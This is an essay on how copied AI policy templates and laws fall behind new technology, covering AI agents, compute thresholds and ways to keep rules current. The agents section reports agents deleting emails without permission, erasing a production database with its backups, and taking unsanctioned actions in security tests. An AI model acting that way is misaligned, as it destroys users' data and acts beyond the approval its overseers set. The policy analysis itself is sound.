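Jurisdictions that copy the same text are likely to share its gaps. Suppose 30 states draft rules independently and each has a 40 percent chance of missing a new capability. About 12 will miss it and 18 will cover it, so researchers can compare the two groups. The chance that all 30 miss it is about one in a trillion. If all 30 copy one text with the same 40 percent chance of missing it, the expected number of states that miss it is still 12, but there is a 40 percent chance that all 30 do and a 60 percent chance that none do.

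Copying therefore doesn't have to make the average rule worse. If the template has only a 20 percent chance of missing the capability, the expected number of states with the gap falls to six. If there are instead three independent templates, each copied by ten states and each with a 40 percent chance of missing the capability, the chance that every state misses it falls from 40 percent to 6.4 percent.

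Shared gaps are easy to find, but it is hard to show that copying caused them. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from 18 state AI committees with a database of risks drawn from 65 documents, mostly research. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human goals and values, while 48 percent of the documents in the database did. The study didn't test for copied wording, and a simpler explanation is that the committees were mostly asking how AI would affect jobs and public services, while the documents in the database were chosen because they classify risks. The toy calculation assumes that drafters working separately make unrelated mistakes, but officials with similar jobs and advisers may well overlook the same things.

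Reliance on templates predicts that governments with the fewest staff will copy the most and revise the least. Hansen and colleagues' comparison of state laws tentatively supports the prediction about copying, although the later study found that legislatures with few resources rewrote complex policies about as much as others did. There seems to be no evidence on whether governments with fewer staff revise less. Memon and colleagues found no clear relation between school spending and the topics in state guidance, but they looked only at the latest version of each document, so they did not measure revision.

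Finally, templates should speed up a government's first response. West Virginia fits this prediction, having published guidance less than three months after TeachAI released its toolkit. But Boston issued AI guidelines for its employees in May 2023, and Tempe, Arizona, followed a month later, before TeachAI or the GovAI Coalition had published a template. Tempe's chief data officer, Stephanie Deitrick, had begun thinking about a framework a year and a half earlier. Sacramento's policy took effect about 22 months after the coalition released the text it resembles. A template probably helps most where nobody has been preparing, but no study has compared otherwise similar governments with and without one.

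Boston's example also shows that an outdated copy doesn't prove copying made it outdated. The city wrote its own guidelines, and by August 2025 its officials were looking to update them. A small town that didn't use an aging template might realistically have no policy.

### AI agents as a new test

AI agents are a new test of reliance on templates because most early templates were written for systems that answer questions or score people. An agent pursues a goal by taking actions in other software. Coates' Canons, the North Carolina local government blog, gives examples such as sorting an inbox, scheduling appointments and updating a database, all with little human involvement.

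The same post describes what can go wrong. In February 2026, a Meta employee reported that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted hundreds of her emails without permission. In April, the coding agent Cursor, running on a Claude model, erased a company's production database and its backups in under nine seconds. That summer, the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents on cybersecurity challenges and recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts.

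Readers can compare the GovAI Coalition's 2024 policy template with its 2025 version and with guidance that six national cybersecurity agencies adopted on May 1, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the guidance.

| | Coalition template, 2024 | Coalition template, 2025 | Cybersecurity agencies, 2026 |
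|---|---|---|---|
| Are agents covered? | Probably, by the general definition of AI | Same | Yes, by name |
| Tasks allowed | No limits specific to agents | Same | Defined, low-risk and non-sensitive tasks |
| Access to other systems | Left to the agency's security policy and risk review | Same | The minimum an agent needs |
| Human approval of actions | No specific rule for agents | Same | Approval checkpoints |
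| Checking after launch | Departments check compliance at least once a year | Same | Continuous monitoring |

The template's definition of AI is broad enough to cover agents, since it includes systems that make decisions "influencing real or virtual environments." An agency must also review the risks when it buys or configures an AI system, so a careful official could insist on a new review before switching on an agent. But the specific safeguards are less suited to agents. The ban on fully automated decisions applies only to those that substantially affect individuals, which may not include deleting a database. Staff must report harm, but in the Cursor case the backups were gone before anyone could have filed a report.

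The GovAI Coalition improved the template in 2025 by extending it to AI that others deploy on an agency's behalf and adding an optional clause for directing employees from blocked chatbots to approved ones. Another optional clause lets a department director approve an AI tool in an emergency and send it to the AI officer for review within 30 days. An agency that adopts that clause unchanged could have an unreviewed agent running in its systems for a month.

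No one has published a count of how many adopters have updated their policies, either to match the 2025 template or to cover AI agents. Adopting the 2025 policy template would not have given them an agent clause, because it doesn't contain one. Agencies could still limit agents in the handbook that accompanies the policy. In April 2026, San José approved an updated AI framework that, according to StateScoop, formalizes how the city evaluates and deploys AI tools.

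Sacramento's policy has its own safeguard, which requires a person to check AI-generated content before anyone uses it. This works for a letter drafted by a chatbot, but an agent that changes a permit record may have acted before there is anything to check.

Utah's draft school framework kept TeachAI's old description of AI literacy, but its drafters added their own material on AI agents. Yongpradit and colleagues had issued a revised toolkit by May 2025, so the draft was behind its source on AI literacy. A researcher who judged the draft only by how closely it matched the latest template would miss the material on agents.

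Several governments have responded to AI agents by publishing supplements. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that agents share the problems of generative AI, such as inaccuracy and poor privacy, but also create risks because they can act, so they need governance beyond Canada's earlier guide to generative AI. The Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle* adds requirements for agents to an existing technical standard and leaves the old criteria in force. One new criterion requires agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from agents. Singapore had reached version 1.5 of a separate framework for agents by May 2026, according to eGovAU's *Singapore's agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026).

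For American officials, the nearest equivalent is probably the Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, which covers oversight, security and accountability for state and local agencies. Agencies that adopt it alongside the GovAI Coalition's policy could cover AI agents without waiting for the coalition to do so. There is no evidence yet on how many agencies have adopted both.

Agents could also expose gaps in the chatbot laws. The model bill by Winters and colleagues defines a chatbot as a system that generates information "in a manner that simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation." That covers an agent that chats with its user while booking a trip, but perhaps not one that monitors an inbox and cancels appointments without talking to anyone. Colorado's law on automated decisions might cover the second agent if the agent materially influenced a decision about a loan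 or a job. A state with both kinds of law would still have no specific rule for an agent that only deletes someone's files.

### Does the compute threshold still find the most capable models?

California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier AI laws to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Training computation is a useful proxy for capability if developers use similar methods, but it becomes a worse one as methods improve, because developers can get the same capability from less computation.

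Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the training computation needed for a given capability every year. A model that would have needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need only an eighth as many three years later:

10^26 / 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

The newer model would be far below the threshold, even though it could do everything the older one could.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question. A rough estimate for the computation is:

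operations per answer ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

A model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^14 operations to process 1,000 tokens and 4 × 10^17 to process a million. The extra computation may let it solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. Neither amount counts toward California's threshold, because the law excludes ordinary use. Training this model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, so the law wouldn't cover the model however long it spent on each answer.

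Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. If legislators want to regulate only the few most capable models, it should rise as developers do larger training runs. If the largest runs reach 10^27 operations, a model trained with 10^26 uses a tenth as much computation and may be far less capable. But if legislators want to regulate every model that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as methods improve. A fixed threshold will gradually become less suited to either purpose.

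The case for keeping a training-compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before starting it, but dangerous capabilities may not be apparent until the model exists. Capability tests also go out of date, and a company can train a model to do well on a known test. The largest developers probably still use more than 10^26 operations to train their newest models, so the threshold likely covers most of the leading models. It is much less useful for identifying which smaller models need attention. Developers often don't publish their training totals, so outsiders usually have to estimate them.

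The threshold became harder to update as it passed from one text to another. Biden's order and SB 1047 left later changes to officials, but SB 53 only requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to its main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and legislators would have to vote on them. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more power, letting it amend the thresholds and designate models below them as posing systemic risk.

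California's recommendations could provide a rare direct test of whether copies lag behind the original. If California legislators change the threshold, researchers can see how long legislators in New York and Illinois take to follow. A delay wouldn't necessarily mean neglect, because those legislators might prefer the old threshold.

### Ways to keep rules current

Legislatures can let an agency update the parts of a law likely to become outdated fastest. Under the chatbot bill by Winters and colleagues, the attorney general would decide which risks companies must test for and what their disclosures must contain. The bill's summary says these rules will keep the law current with new technology, but its text allows only rules "necessary to implement this Act." That power may not extend to adding silent agents to the definition of a chatbot.

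Rulemaking takes money and technical staff, and public comment on a proposed rule can last for months. Companies can also sue, arguing that the agency exceeded its authority, and may not know which requirements apply until a court decides. If 30 attorneys general write separate rules under the same model bill, companies lose some of the benefit of matching statutes, unless the attorneys general copy one another too.

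Scheduled review is less risky legally, but a promise to review doesn't seem to have much effect by itself. In the coding by Memon and colleagues, 17 of the 36 school guidance documents commit to a review cycle. Five of those 17 are dated 2026, compared with four of the 19 without a commitment. Four documents in each group mention AI companions. These numbers are small, and a department may have reviewed its guidance and decided to change nothing. Still, four of the documents with a review commitment are dated 2024, so either their review cycles are long or their reviews produced no visible changes.

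A review probably works better if the reviewer has specific questions to answer. Coates' Canons suggests asking, for example, which tools employees use now and which capabilities have appeared since the last update. It also recommends an extra review whenever technology, the law or the government's own use of AI changes significantly. Reviews mainly take staff time, which is what small governments are most likely to lack.

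An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators because doing nothing ends the law. ALEC's model AI act, for example, has a one-year limit. A useful protection could disappear because legislators are busy or opponents block its renewal. Companies may also delay spending on compliance if they expect the law to lapse. A one-year limit would be especially awkward in states such as Texas, where the legislature normally meets every other year. Legislators could avoid some of these problems by putting the expiry date only on parts likely to become outdated, such as a list of exempt products.

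Version histories take almost no work to keep and carry little legal risk. Only ten of the 36 school documents have one, and Memon and colleagues sometimes couldn't tell when a state had issued or updated its guidance. They cite North Carolina and Missouri as good examples. For copied text, the most useful entry would be the version of the template that the drafters used. The GovAI Coalition could then tell a city what had changed in the template since the city copied it. But a version history only shows that a text is old, and someone still has to update it.

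A law can also refer to the latest version of an outside text, as Colorado's repealed 2024 act and Texas's current law do with NIST documents. Courts may object to the delegation, companies have to monitor a document that lawmakers don't control, and its publisher may weaken or withdraw it.

A rule that refers to a fixed version of a standard avoids the delegation problem, but that version can still become outdated. The U.S. Justice Department's 2024 rule on state and local government websites requires version 2.1 of a set of web accessibility guidelines that began as voluntary. Governments know exactly which text applies, but version 2.2 had already come out in 2023.

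Definitions based on function, such as "automated decision system," usually last longer than those based on a technology. A law about software that influences hiring can apply to a scoring formula, a chatbot or an agent. But broad definitions can also cover spreadsheets and other ordinary tools, so companies ask for exemptions. These exemptions then need updating, especially if they name particular products. A definition based on function can also fail when a new capability is a new function, as with the agent that never holds a conversation.

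Lebanon's officials use a simpler method. They separate the text that should last from the text that will change. Melanie McDonough, the city's chief innovation and AI officer, told Route Fifty that guidelines are easier to change than policy and can be updated to warn employees about a particular feature. The GovAI Coalition's split between policy and handbook allows the same thing, as does Australia's supplement, although agencies that use agents must now read two documents. The flexible text may get less public scrutiny, since officials can often change it without a council vote.

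Vagueness is the easiest way to make a text last, but it leaves out useful detail. Memon and colleagues found that state guidance often does not specify who should evaluate vendors or carry out other tasks. They acknowledge that more specific guidance could quickly become outdated or overburden school districts. However, guidance is easier to revise than legislation, so being specific is less risky. Five of the eight states whose guidance discusses AI companions had not passed a law on the subject, which suggests that guidance can sometimes come before legislation.

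The right remedy depends on what is likely to change. Somebody needs the authority to adjust a compute threshold, while a city's list of approved chatbots may need only a named employee and a date for the next check. For copied rules, the best first steps seem to be recording the template's version and naming someone to watch for updates, because these take little effort and don't give anyone else power over the text.

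### Uniformity or experimentation

The best argument for uniform text is that it can make both compliance and correction easier. If 30 cities use the same vendor form and somebody finds a gap, the vendor can write one correction for all of them, while 30 separate forms might need 30 corrections, each drafted by someone who may not understand the problem. Small governments benefit most because they can use the work of better-staffed ones. But if adopters don't hear about a correction or don't put it into effect, uniform text spreads the original mistake more reliably than the correction.

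Experimentation has the advantage when nobody yet knows which rule works. In the toy example, the 12 states that missed a new capability can learn from the 18 that cover it, and researchers can compare the results. But somebody has to measure what happened, and the states may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. The technology may also have changed by the time the results arrive, so legislators may not learn much about 2026 agents by comparing rules for 2024 chatbots.

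A binding national rule would save companies from comparing state laws, and Congress could fix a gap everywhere at once. But if Congress barred states from adding requirements, no state could fill the gap while Congress decided what to do. A national minimum would let states act, though companies would again have to track differences between state laws.

Some parts of a rule benefit more from uniformity than others. Asking vendors for the same technical information in thirty different ways will mostly create paperwork, and a common form for reporting incidents would make it easier to compare what goes wrong in different places. Officials can learn more from letting the safeguards vary. For example, some agencies could require a person to approve every change an AI agent makes to a record, while others require approval only for changes that are hard to undo. If both groups reported errors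 and delays in the same way, officials could find out whether the extra approvals were worth the time.
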